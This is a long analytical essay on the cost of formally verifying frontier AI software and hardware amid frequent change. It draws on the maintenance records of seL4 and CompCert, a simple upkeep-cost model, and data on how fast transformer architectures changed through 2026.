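# Changing AI architectures and software: when to invest in verifying frontier AI components

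## What can be verified in a frontier AI system, and why does change threaten the investment?

Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that a program or chip meets a written specification on every allowed input. Testing is weaker because engineers check the output for only some inputs. Computer scientists have pursued verification since the 1960s, and a few well-known systems have extensive proofs, including seL4, an operating-system kernel (the most privileged part of an operating system), and CompCert, a C compiler. Proofs on that scale have usually taken experts years.

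A frontier AI system is one of the most capable current models together with the software and hardware that train and run it. Faults in that software or hardware can corrupt a model's answers or leak one customer's data to another, which is a reason to prove parts of the system correct. But a proof holds only for the program it describes, and developers keep changing the model design, rewriting the code that runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and moving to new chips. This repeated replacement or rewriting of components, known as churn, raises the question of whether a verification project that takes years can pay for itself if the component may be gone before the proof is complete.

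### A proof about a very small program

For example, a function might have to return the largest element of a non-empty list of whole numbers. The implementation is the code, which takes the first element as the best so far, goes through the list, and updates the best so far whenever an element is larger. The specification states precisely what the function must do: the returned value *m* must be an element of the list, and no element of the list can be greater than *m*.

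A test on the list 3, 9, 4 shows that the function returns 9 for that list. The proof has to cover lists of every length, and it can do so by showing that after the function has read *k* elements, the best so far is one of those *k* and none of them exceeds it. This is clearly true when *k* is 1. Suppose it is true for some *k*, and the function reads one more element. If the new element is larger than the best so far, it becomes the new best, and it is larger than all the earlier elements. Otherwise, the best so far stays the same, and the new element does not exceed it. Either way the claim holds for *k* + 1, so it holds when the function has read the whole list, which is what the specification requires.

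Engineers write arguments like this in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. At its core is a proof checker, which accepts a step only if a fixed rule of logic permits it, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who has worked on both verification and testing, points out that this also holds for language models, because a wrong proof from a model wastes time but the checker will reject it. Engineers can also use an SMT solver, an automatic tool that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied. The engineer supplies the claim about the loop, and the solver looks for numbers that would break it in the step from *k* to *k* + 1. If the solver proves that there are none, that step needs no hand-written proof.

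If the first half of the specification is dropped, the function only has to return something no element exceeds. A function that adds up the absolute values of the list's elements meets this weaker specification. The proof is valid and the checker accepts it, but the function is useless. No checker can catch this kind of mistake. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) make the general point in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that people start from an informal idea of what a program should do, so the step to a formal statement must be informal too.

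A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler translates the code faithfully, that the chip executes it correctly and that the proof checker has no bug. These assumptions sometimes fail. When Donaldson gave talks on proving properties of GPU programs, people often asked whether they could trust the GPU compiler. An undergraduate he recruited then built a random test program generator and used it to find more than 50 bugs in compilers for OpenCL, a GPU programming language. His group later tested commercial equivalence checkers, which are meant to prove that two versions of a program or design compute the same result. Chip designers rely on these tools to approve designs, but some of the tools could be made to prove false statements. Donaldson is not fully convinced that bugs in verification tools do much harm in practice.

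### The layers of a frontier AI system

A question typed into a chatbot sets off work in about seven layers of software and hardware. From the most abstract to the most physical, they are:

| Layer | What it does | A property worth proving |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | Defines the mathematical function that turns input text and trained weights into a prediction | The prediction at each position depends only on the text before it |
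| GPU kernels | Carry out single operations, such as attention or matrix multiplication, with thousands of parallel threads | Each computes the intended function, whatever order the threads run in |
| Compiler | Translates a description of the model into machine code for a given chip | The machine code computes what the description defines |
| Training framework and communication library | Spread a model over many chips and move numbers between them | The distributed computation matches the undivided model |
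| Serving software | Routes and batches users' requests and stores intermediate results for reuse | No user's data can affect or reach another user |
| Drivers and hypervisor | Drivers operate the chips; the hypervisor divides one physical machine into several virtual ones | No virtual machine can read or alter another's memory |
| Chip | Performs the arithmetic | The multiplier returns the correctly rounded result for every pair of inputs |

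The training stack is the framework, compiler, GPU kernels, communication libraries and drivers used for training. Much of it exists to translate models written in a framework such as PyTorch into GPU kernels for particular hardware. Compilers or expert engineers do this translation, and redoing it can be profitable. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) cites a report by the chipmaker Nvidia of a 27% gain in one year on a standard GPT-3 training benchmark, on the same 512 GPUs, from software improvements alone. If engineers can prove that a compiler always translates correctly, they avoid some of the work of re-verifying changed code. Such a compiler is a verified generator, a program proved to produce only correct code, so its outputs need no proofs of their own.

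Verifying that a GPU kernel "computes the intended function" can take a lot of work. Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, explain that threads run in groups of 32, and that these groups form larger blocks, with separate areas of memory shared at different levels. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes which goes first. The result can then depend on timing, and the timing that produces a wrong result may never occur in testing.

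Floating-point arithmetic causes a different problem. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A faster GPU kernel often adds in a different order from the original, so a specification that required identical bits would reject many good optimisations. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues therefore prove that two GPU kernels perform the same calculation on exact real numbers. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* reports faulty kernels that pass such checks, and so includes floating-point behaviour in the proof. "Verified" can mean either guarantee, and the two are not interchangeable.

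Engineers can sometimes use a simpler version of a program as its specification instead of writing one from scratch. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) does this for GPU kernels optimised by people, language models or compilers. For distributed training, *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes TrainVerify, a tool that proves that the plan for running a model across many devices is mathematically equivalent to the undivided model. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) applies the same idea to models split up for inference (running a model after training).

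Inference software has an unusually clean specification for its size. As Donaldson observes, a transformer (the design behind current language models) computes its next token, or fragment of text, as a well-defined function of the weights and the preceding tokens. The serving software should compute that function however elaborate its caching and batching, and his Keystone project aims to prove that it does. Lower in the stack, Mulligan (2025) announced in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that Amazon had put a formally verified component into its cloud machines to enforce isolation between virtual machines.

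Three faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025 illustrate what proofs at these layers might prevent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that at first sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers with the wrong configuration. According to InfoQ (2025), the share reached 16% in the worst hour. A misconfiguration on another set of servers corrupted output, and a latent compiler bug broke an operation that picks out the most likely next tokens, a close relative of the list function above. A correct proof of the compiler would have ruled out that bug. A proof might also have prevented the routing error, but only if someone had first specified which requests belong on which servers. A proof of the server code might well have assumed a correct configuration, and then it would not have prevented the corrupted output.

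### Proofs about software and proofs about weights

All of these properties concern the machinery that computes a model's function, not whether the function is good. That depends mostly on the weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so even flawless software will compute a harmful answer if the weights lead to one.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used testing library Hypothesis, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that weights are "completely intractable to reason about". He says that even a model with a few billion weights is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle, and that treating its floating-point numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant. He also doubts that anyone can write the specification, because proving an AI model safe in the world requires a formal model of the world, and someone must then show that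 the world model is accurate. His example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, which would require biological knowledge that nobody yet has.

A toy case shows how quickly the computation needed for verification can grow. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The crude way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million lists, which takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Each further number in the list multiplies the count of inputs by 64, so there are about 8 × 10²⁸ times as many lists of 20 numbers as lists of four.

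To do better, the researchers worked out that the models attend far more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. One proof used the network's structure to check only lists of at most three distinct values. It needed about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%. A shorter proof, at about 2²¹ operations, guaranteed only 70.2%. Much of the loss in guaranteed accuracy comes from small approximation errors, which a proof has to assume combine in the worst possible way. In some attempts, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the guarantee worthless.

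The computation required for the 95.3% proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary (the number of distinct tokens) times the square of the input length. If both are 100,000, a plausible size for a large language model, the proof takes about 10²⁵ steps, even for a one-layer model that only finds a maximum. Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, regards the paper as approximately a negative result, reasoning that if the computation is barely below cubic on a toy problem, there is no hope of doing the same for a frontier model. Gross is more optimistic. He told Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that he had not met a fundamental obstacle to scaling up such proofs, and described efforts to fine-tune networks to reduce the noise that weakens the bounds. His optimism is about future research, since the 2024 result covers only a one-layer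 model.

Gross and colleagues split each of those proofs into a theorem that holds for any weights in the given architecture and a calculation on the particular weights. After retraining, only the calculation has to run again. In frontier systems, the realistic candidates for proof are the software and hardware around the weights, and the work needed to re-verify them after a change depends heavily on whether engineers can divide the proofs in a similar way.

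### The objection from 1979

The objection that software changes too fast to be worth verifying is much older than modern AI. De Millo and colleagues spent most of their 1979 paper disputing the idea that program proofs could earn trust as mathematical proofs do. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read the proof, rework it and use the result, and nobody, they thought, would ever do that with a long verification of a billing system. But they also raised the problem of maintenance, writing that a sufficiently fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying a significant piece of software "if he could be assured that the software ...". A working system's specification changes daily or hourly, unlike that of a textbook algorithm, which can last for centuries.

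That alone would show only that proofs need upkeep. But they saw no reason to expect a changed program to take less work to verify than its first version had, or a proof to carry over even to a program that differs by a single line. They argued that programs are discontinuous, meaning that one altered line can wreck a large system in ways nobody predicts. They also saw no reason to think that the proof of a large system could be the sum of proofs of its parts, which would have limited how much of the proof a change could invalidate. They rejected the suggestion that air-traffic control or missile systems might justify the expense, saying that verifying any such system was impossible.

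Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied in a letter to the editor of the same journal that year, later wrote that the paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions from them. He thought it presented a false choice between ignoring verification and believing in a version of it that only its most naive supporters held. The claim about modified programs was also a guess, because by the paper's own account nobody had yet verified a working system, so there was no record of what happened to a proof when such a system changed. seL4 and CompCert have since begun to provide such a record.

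Recent work on GPUs raises a similar objection. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues write that GPU programming models and hardware features "evolve faster than their formalizations", and conclude that verifying optimised production GPU kernels directly remains impractical. The 1979 objection concerned changes to the program, whereas here the verifier's mathematical description of the hardware may be out of date before anyone starts verifying the program. Donaldson, who quotes the 1979 passage at length, expects its objection to become much weaker if language models can update proofs as the code changes.

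### Three quantities

Whether changes to a component undermine the investment in verifying it depends on how often they occur, how much of the proof each one invalidates, and how much it costs to restore that part. The replacement rate is the number of times a year that a component changes enough to invalidate its proof, and re-verification is the work of restoring the proof.

The list function shows how widely the amount of lost proof work can vary. Renaming a variable loses none. If an engineer speeds the function up by having many threads compare elements in pairs and then compare the winners, the specification stays the same, but the claim about the best of the first *k* elements no longer describes the code, so the proof needs a new central argument. If the list instead holds floating-point numbers, it may include a special value, "not a number", for which the test "is larger than" is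 always false. The function returns this value whenever a list begins with it, so somebody has to decide what "largest" should mean before any proving can resume. The assumption that every change takes as much work as starting over is therefore too strong, at least for a dozen lines of code. Whether it holds for a large system has to be measured.

The work of maintaining a proof is roughly *r* × *f* × *c* a year, where *r* is the number of times the component is replaced each year, *f* is the fraction of the proof lost each time, and *c* is the work needed to write the whole proof again. For example, suppose a proof takes 24 person-months, the lower end of the 1979 estimate, and the component changes four times a year. If each change destroys the whole proof, maintenance takes 96 person-months a year, or eight people working full time. If each change destroys a twentieth of the proof, it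 takes just under five person-months. If each change destroys the whole proof but writing one takes a tenth of the work, it takes a little under ten. A project can therefore sustain a high replacement rate if either *f* or *c* is small enough.

Proofs take time as well as money. The lead time of a proof is the time from starting work to having a proof that covers the component in use. If the lead time is two years and every quarterly release invalidates the work done so far, the component in use will never have a valid proof, whatever the budget.

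## What did change cost the verified operating-system kernels and compilers?

On 29 July 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof of seL4, and its members and successors have been changing the code and repairing the proof ever since. seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel that contains only the functions that need full control of the hardware, such as switching between programs, passing messages and controlling access to memory. Drivers, file systems and networking run on top of it as ordinary programs. The developers have published enough figures to test the 1979 guess that a changed program would be no easier to verify than a new one.

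### The first proof

The developers' main paper, *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*, reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. The proof covers about 7,500 lines of the C and assumes that the rest of the code, the compiler and the hardware are correct. The proof is 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 3,500 printed pages according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4.

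The proof connects three descriptions of the system. The most abstract one defines what each operation does. For example, when seL4 chooses which program runs next, this description allows any program that is ready. The middle description specifies how seL4 makes that choice, using queues, priorities and time slices. The third is the C code. The team proved that the middle description allows everything the C code does, and that the abstract description allows everything the middle one allows.

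Much of the labour went into establishing about 80 invariants, which are facts that every operation must preserve, such as that no two objects overlap in memory. Invariants take a lot of work because somebody has to show that nothing in the code breaks them, including operations that seem unrelated. The first stage of the proof, between the abstract and middle descriptions, took almost three times as much work as the second, and 80% of that first stage went into establishing invariants. Changes can also be laborious, because one that breaks an invariant can disturb proofs throughout the system.

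The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. Around nine went into tools, libraries and proof languages that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof itself. The developers expected that a similar microkernel, verified in the same way, would need six person-years of proof and eight overall. The eight person-years would be twice what a standard formula for estimating effort gives for writing such software without a proof.

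Later estimates from the same group vary. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues put the cost of verification for embedded systems at about five times that of good conventional engineering, though they considered it cheaper than full high-assurance certification. Klein's 2016 talk of the same name gave a factor of two to three. All of these estimates come from people who had built verified systems and wanted others to do the same, so I would not rely heavily on the lowest one.

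The first stage of the proof also led to some 300 changes in the abstract description and 200 in the middle one. About half of these changes fixed design mistakes, and the rest made the proving easier. The second stage uncovered 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of which had also come up in testing, early use or static analysis. The developers say they could not have finished on time without the freedom to rearrange the code in discussion with its designers.

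### The price of a change

seL4's developers say they cannot precisely estimate the effort of re-verification, but their paper reports how much work several kinds of change took while they were building the kernel and its proof in stages.

| Change | Extent | Work to re-verify |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation with no visible effect on behaviour | Small, and made repeatedly | Always low, roughly in proportion to the size of the change |
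| Independent feature: a system call that batches several existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than one person-week |
| Large cross-cutting feature: interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Altered about 12% of the prototype's code and added another 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the time spent on verification until then |
| Change to a basic mechanism: reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort |

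A capability in seL4 is a token that identifies an object and carries rights to it, and a program can do only what its capabilities allow. Reply capabilities were added to optimise the common case in which one program sends another a request and waits for the answer. The new code was short, but it violated invariants about capability use that the existing proof relied on. Adding interrupts and page tables was a much larger change, but it needed only minor adjustments to the old invariants. Relative to the amount of code, reply capabilities took roughly five times as much effort to re-verify as interrupts and page tables.

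If one person-year was 17% of the original effort, that effort was about six person-years, which fits the team's remark that it made the change after finishing only the first stage. The same change is about 9% of the 11 person-years that the whole proof eventually took.

Donaldson cites the reply-capabilities episode as the kind of trouble that De Millo and colleagues anticipated in 1979. That seems half right. A small edit did have large and scattered consequences, as they had warned. But even in this case, which the developers present as bad news, re-verification took a fraction of the original work, and in the easy cases it took days. In the formula *r* × *f* × *c*, the share of the work repeated, *f*, ranged from almost nothing to about a third. One change a year on the scale of reply capabilities would occupy one proof engineer full time, and one every quarter would occupy four.

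Verified code does not need fixes for implementation bugs, which are a common reason for changing other software. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* page reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code in more than 15 years. None of the developers subtract the work this saves from their upkeep figures, though a fair account should.

### Seventeen years of upkeep

The seL4 proof had grown to around 500,000 lines by 2015 (Trustworthy Systems), a million by 2021 (Klein and Kolanski, 2021, *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification*), and well over a million by March 2026 (Heiser, 2026, *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*). The kernel's code has meanwhile stayed at roughly 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

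Much of this growth came from adding new assurance rather than maintaining existing proofs as the code changed. The team proved that seL4 enforces integrity (a program cannot change data without authorisation) and confidentiality (it cannot learn data without authorisation). It also built tools that check the compiled machine code against the C, so that users no longer have to trust the compiler, and extended the proofs to new families of processors. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) lists 32-bit Arm, 64-bit x86 and 64-bit RISC-V, with work on 64-bit Arm just starting.

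Verifying seL4 on a new processor takes substantial work even though most of seL4's behaviour stays the same. The developers proved the RISC-V properties one at a time. By August 2021 they had proved integrity but not confidentiality, according to microkerneldude's *seL4 integrity enforcement proved for RISC-V* (2021), a post on Heiser's blog. On 64-bit Arm, about four years passed between Andronick's remark and the confidentiality proof, which the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced in 2026. The security proofs for that port had to cover virtual processors and floating-point units for the first time. Their contents can stay in physical registers when seL4 switches programs, so the engineers needed new proof techniques to show that nothing leaks.

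Every processor added also increases the work required for later changes. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, notes that any optimisation of the code requires updated proofs for all the verified configurations. Klein and Kolanski also count sources of change unrelated to the code, such as new versions of the proof assistant and the tidying of old proofs to make them run faster or read better.

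Gerwin Klein (2015) wrote on the seL4 project's mailing list that updating the proof was significant work, but not so bad that the team doubted it could continue. He called predicting how much work a re-proof would take a bit of a black art. Most cases were easy, but a change to something central could invalidate a lot of the proof, and the team tried to pick changes that suited the way seL4 already worked. Anyone who wanted a verified feature outside the team's plans had to fund it. A slide in his 2016 talk gave a colleague's view that verification is fast but maintenance goes on forever.

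Six years after that email, Klein and Kolanski concluded that a team can maintain high assurance continually and on commercial terms, although it still takes time and is not cheap. They had an interest in that conclusion because their company, Proofcraft, depended on it, but the record supports their main point. The functional correctness proof has been kept up to date with the verified versions of seL4 since 2009.

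seL4 did lose one guarantee, an upper limit on how long any of its operations could take, which matters for systems such as flight controllers. The team's analysis depended on instruction timings that Arm stopped publishing, and seL4 moved to 64-bit processors and a new scheduling design. Sillitoe (2026) says the original analysis became "completely meaningless". Researchers have recently re-established such a limit for RISC-V, where open processor designs let them work out the timings themselves.

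### Features that waited

The proof kept up with changes partly because it did not cover some features. In a 2015 email, Klein mentions an experimental branch that held new features, some of them for a while, until they were ready for verification.

The longest documented wait that ended in a proof was for seL4's support for mixed-criticality systems, in which safety-critical tasks share a processor with less important ones. For example, a network driver might get at most two microseconds of processor time in every ten, so that it can never starve a control loop. The feature was on the roadmap in Klein's 2016 talk. In a comment under microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021), Heiser wrote that its verification was under way but not fully funded. The seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* reports that a donation from a member company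 later paid for the framework of theorems covering about 500 C functions. In March 2026 Heiser still expected the verification to finish in 2027. By July 2026, ten years after the roadmap, the seL4 Foundation had announced the proof of functional correctness on RISC-V, the largest part of the verification. The engineers still have to adapt the proof for 64-bit Arm.

Verifying seL4 on several processor cores has taken longer still. The original paper limited the proof to one core and listed a multicore version as future work. An early attempt is on hold for lack of funding, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Multicore seL4 Verification* page. At the seL4 developers' summit, Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, called seL4 the world's most highly assured operating-system kernel, but "only when running on a single core". The current plan is a multikernel,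 which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core and shares as little as possible between the copies. Heiser reported in 2026 that its verification was in progress.

The third case is time protection, another item from the 2016 roadmap. Two programs that share a processor also share its caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data. If one program pushes the other's data out of a cache, the second program's next read is slower, and it can infer what the first was doing. seL4 can prevent this by dividing or clearing the caches and padding the time taken to switch programs, but proving that it does so has been difficult. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, explains that the first approach recorded every memory address that seL4 touched and checked that each belonged to the right program. Because the C code touches addresses that the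 abstract description never mentions, the checks still disrupted the existing proofs in more than 685 places after the researchers had repaired others.

They then restated the property as an invariant, which says that seL4's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), this change removed the main cause of the breakages. As of June 2026, the proof for the abstract description was still in progress, and connecting it to the C code was the next step. Both approaches aimed at the same guarantee, which suggests that *f* depends on how engineers formulate a property as well as on what they change.

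A shortage of money explains part of these delays, but the public record does not show how much was due to money and how much to technical difficulty. Anyone who needed the features in the meantime had to run them unverified, which carried a risk. seL4 17.0.0, released in 2026, focused on fixing faults in unverified configurations and in code the proofs did not cover. Some of the fixes affected security, and Anthropic had reported some of the faults.

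### Does proof size grow with the square of the specification?

Heiser says verified systems should be kept small because verification effort grows quadratically with the size of the specification. If so, a specification ten times as large would take a hundred times the work. When verifying a training stack, the size of the specification could therefore matter more than how often the stack changes.

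The evidence supports only a narrower version of the rule. Klein, Andronick and colleagues compared the size of theorem statements from six projects, measured by the number of distinct definitions each involves, with the number of lines needed to prove them. Four of the projects were parts of the seL4 proof, and two came from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs. Within each project, proof length rose roughly with the square of statement size, but the multiplying factor differed widely between projects.

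The relationship was usually much weaker until the researchers idealised the statements by leaving out definitions that the proof never used. A manager planning a project has no finished proof and would have to guess which definitions those are. A later study of about 200 articles in the archive found a good quadratic fit in only about 50, although software verification was well represented among them. Klein and colleagues separately found that effort rises linearly with the length of a proof, and that the size of seL4's code rises linearly with the size of its specification. Together, these findings suggest that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, but the researchers warn that the three studies did not measure quite the same things. They also looked only at writing proofs for the first time, not at maintaining them.

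The effort of adding interrupts and page tables to seL4 gives a rough check on the quadratic rule. The code grew by 37%, so under a strict quadratic rule the work would have grown by about 88% (1.37² ≈ 1.88). The team reported 32%. The comparison is crude, since the earlier work included learning how to do the job, but it suggests that a team extending a proof can avoid some of the quadratic growth in effort when new features don't affect old invariants.

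Dividing a system into parts could help more. Under the quadratic rule, a specification of 100 units would take 10,000 units of effort, while ten separate parts of ten units each would take 1,000 in total. Heiser calls this kind of calculation highly optimistic because the parts need extra specification where they meet, and he adds that a microkernel has little internal modularity to exploit. An AI training stack already has layers with interfaces between them, so it may benefit more from this approach if somebody can specify those interfaces.

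### CompCert

CompCert, a C compiler, is a verified generator, so users can rewrite their programs as often as they like without changing its proof. Only changes to the compiler itself, the C language or the target processor require new proof work.

Donaldson breaks down CompCert's original 42,000 lines of Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. About 6,000 lines are the compiler, 4,000 define the meaning of the source, intermediate and target languages, and the remaining 32,000 prove the compiler correct. That is more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler, compared with about 23 lines of Isabelle for each line of C in seL4. The ratios involve different languages and proof assistants, so they do not show that compilers are four times easier to verify than kernels.

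CompCert first targeted PowerPC and Arm processors, and later versions added x86 and RISC-V. It has also become a commercial product. Xavier Leroy, who led the project, reported in 2009 that its PowerPC code ran about 12% slower than the output of GCC, a standard unverified compiler, at a common optimisation setting. CompCert's published figures describe the finished proof. They do not show how much effort individual changes took, which seL4's figures do, so they are weaker evidence about the effort of re-verification.

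Tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, provide evidence about where a proof's protection stops. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers with Csmith, which generates random programs. They found bugs in GCC and LLVM that silently produced wrong code. In about six years of processor time, they did not find in CompCert the optimisation bugs they had seen in every other compiler. The faults they did find were outside what the proof covered, in an unverified part of the front end and in an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor. Whenever a compiler gains a new target, somebody has to write another such description, and the proof's guarantee depends on that description being correct and complete.

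### How far the comparison carries to AI

Both projects had a fairly stable language and hardware to prove things about. The C standard changes slowly, and processor makers keep old instructions working because customers depend on them. seL4's interface has been less stable than its reputation suggests. Version 15.0.0, released on 31 March 2026 (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2026, *seL4 15.0.0*), broke compatibility with earlier versions, and so did the two major releases that followed it within the year. A verified system can evidently survive interface changes when the people who make them are also responsible for the proof.

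The harder condition for an AI laboratory to meet is limiting how its code is written and run. The seL4 team wrote in a restricted form of C, with no `goto` statements and no calls through function pointers. It kept interrupts off during most operations and stayed on a single core. Even with these limits, seL4's speed is comparable to that of other fast microkernels. But frontier AI gets its performance from thousands of chips working in parallel, and a proof limited to sequential code would miss many of the errors that can occur there. CompCert's 12% loss of speed would also be serious in an industry where a year of software tuning alone can bring a 27% gain, as Nvidia reported.

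Klein, Andronick and colleagues say they made seL4 general enough to use in many products without re-verification, to get the most from their investment. Heiser thinks the effort "can only be justified for such a highly reusable artifact". At 2009 prices, verification might be justified for software that isolates one customer's virtual machine from another's, since many services can depend on the same code, but probably not for a GPU kernel tuned for one model on one chip.

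A large AI laboratory could overcome one obstacle that held seL4 back, a lack of funding, because the sums Proofcraft and its partners spent years seeking are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. It could also copy their practice of putting new features in an unverified version until the proof catches up. But an AI company usually wants its customers on the newest version, so much of the time the proof would cover a version the company was trying to retire.

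## How fast do the parts of a frontier AI system change?

Nobody controls a whole frontier AI system as closely as the seL4 team controls its kernel. Model designers, GPU programmers, framework maintainers and chipmakers work on separate schedules, and a change by one often forces changes on the others.

### Function, algorithm and code

Attention, the operation through which a transformer uses earlier tokens to interpret the current one, can change in three ways that matter differently to a proof. For each token the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. It scores the current query against every key so far, then averages the values with weights that depend on the scores:

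output = (e^s₁·v₁ + … + e^sₙ·vₙ) / (e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ)

Softmax converts the scores into weights. If a designer limits the sum to the latest 1,000 tokens, the mathematical function changes, so the old specification no longer describes the model.

A programmer may instead keep the function and change the algorithm that computes it. The obvious method writes a huge table of scores, one for every pair of tokens, to the GPU's slow main memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention, an algorithm from 2022, processes the keys one tile at a time and keeps only the largest score so far, a running total of the weights and a running weighted sum. It subtracts the largest score from every exponent to keep the numbers small.

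Suppose two tokens have scores 1 and 3. After the first token, the total is e^(1−1) = 1 and the weighted sum is v₁. The second score is a new maximum, so the algorithm multiplies both by e^(1−3) = e⁻² before adding the new terms. The total becomes e⁻² + 1 and the sum becomes e⁻²v₁ + v₂. Dividing the sum by the total gives exactly the formula's result, at least on real numbers.

A programmer can also keep the function and the algorithm and rewrite only the code for one chip. This changes which threads do which work, where intermediate results are stored and which instructions multiply the matrices.

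### The model since 2017

The original transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward network that processes every token separately. A residual connection adds each layer's output to its input, and a normalisation step keeps the numbers in a manageable range. Nearly all current language models still have this basic structure.

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of dated fact sheets on open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights), shows that attention has changed most, mainly to save memory. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache that grows with the text. The original design, multi-head attention, runs several attention calculations, or "heads", side by side, each with its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set. Multi-head latent attention,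 which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, stores the keys and values in compressed form and expands them when needed. Of the 138 models in Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 96 use grouped-query attention or a close relative, 36 use latent attention, and four still use the original design.

Sharing or compressing the cache makes it smaller, but the model still compares every token with the whole text. Designers have therefore replaced some or all of the full-attention layers with layers that need less computation. A sliding-window layer compares each token only with recent ones, often between 128 and 2,048 of them. Sparse attention uses a small scoring network to pick out the earlier tokens that seem most relevant and skips the rest. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size table that stores information from earlier tokens.

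*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes Kimi Delta Attention, a kind of linear attention. For each new token, it looks up the value that the table *W* already holds under the token's key, compares it with the new value and writes in the difference, while older entries fade. The new table is *WD* + β(*v* − *WDk*)*k*ᵀ, where *k* and *v* are the key and value, β sets the strength of the correction and *D* holds the fading rates. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that if all the rates are equal, this reduces to an earlier design called Gated DeltaNet. The AliceAI developers switched from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention in most of their model's attention layers after the newer design raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points in experiments on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters.

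The other parts have changed less:

- **Position encoding** tells attention where each token stands. GPT-2 added a learned vector for each position. Most later models use rotary encoding, which turns queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. In 2026 several models, including Meta's, use it only in sliding-window layers, and Kimi K3 does without it.
- **Normalisation** came after each layer in 2017 and before it in GPT-2. Raschka describes how most designers then adopted a simpler formula, RMSNorm, while OLMo 2 moved the step back after the layer and Gemma 3 put it in both places.
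- **Expert routing** replaces one feed-forward network with many and sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek V3 uses 9 of its experts at a time, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active. The idea has lasted, but the details have not. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the V3 routing framework yet changes the formula that scores experts, and in the first few layers it picks experts by a fixed rule based on the token.
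- **Residual connections** were stable for longest. DeepSeek V4 replaced the single stream between blocks with several parallel ones that it mixes at each step. Kimi K3 instead builds a layer's input from a weighted mixture of earlier results. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) had already proposed a different version of that mixture two months before Kimi K3 came out.

The dates in Raschka's gallery show how often these changes reach a released model. In many releases, the developers changed the training but not the architecture.

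| Family | 2026 releases with the same basic design | Releases that changed the function |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | K2.5 (January), K2.6 (April), K2.7 Code (June) | K3 (July): linear attention in about three quarters of layers, new residuals. K3.1 Pro (November): sparse attention in the other layers |
| GLM | GLM-5 (February), GLM-5.1 (April) | 5.2 (June): layers share their selection of tokens. 5.3-Flash (August): mostly linear attention, parallel residual streams. 5.4 (November): back to sparse latent attention, with 28 middle layers run twice |
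| MiniMax | M2.5 (February), M2.7 (March) | M3 (June): sparse attention in 57 of 60 layers. M3.1-Flash (October): in all 60 |
| Qwen | 3.5 (February), 3.6 (April), 3.8 (August) | 3.8-Flash-Next (August, experimental): sparse attention in place of full attention |
| DeepSeek | None | V4 (April): compressed attention. V4.1-Flash (September): a different compressed attention, and a stack split into two halves |

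Kimi, GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek went 10 to 20 weeks between design changes. Qwen's main design lasted at least six months, and Kimi K2.5's design was already in use before January. So a specification of a whole model's architecture might last half a year in a stable family and less than three months in a fast-moving one.

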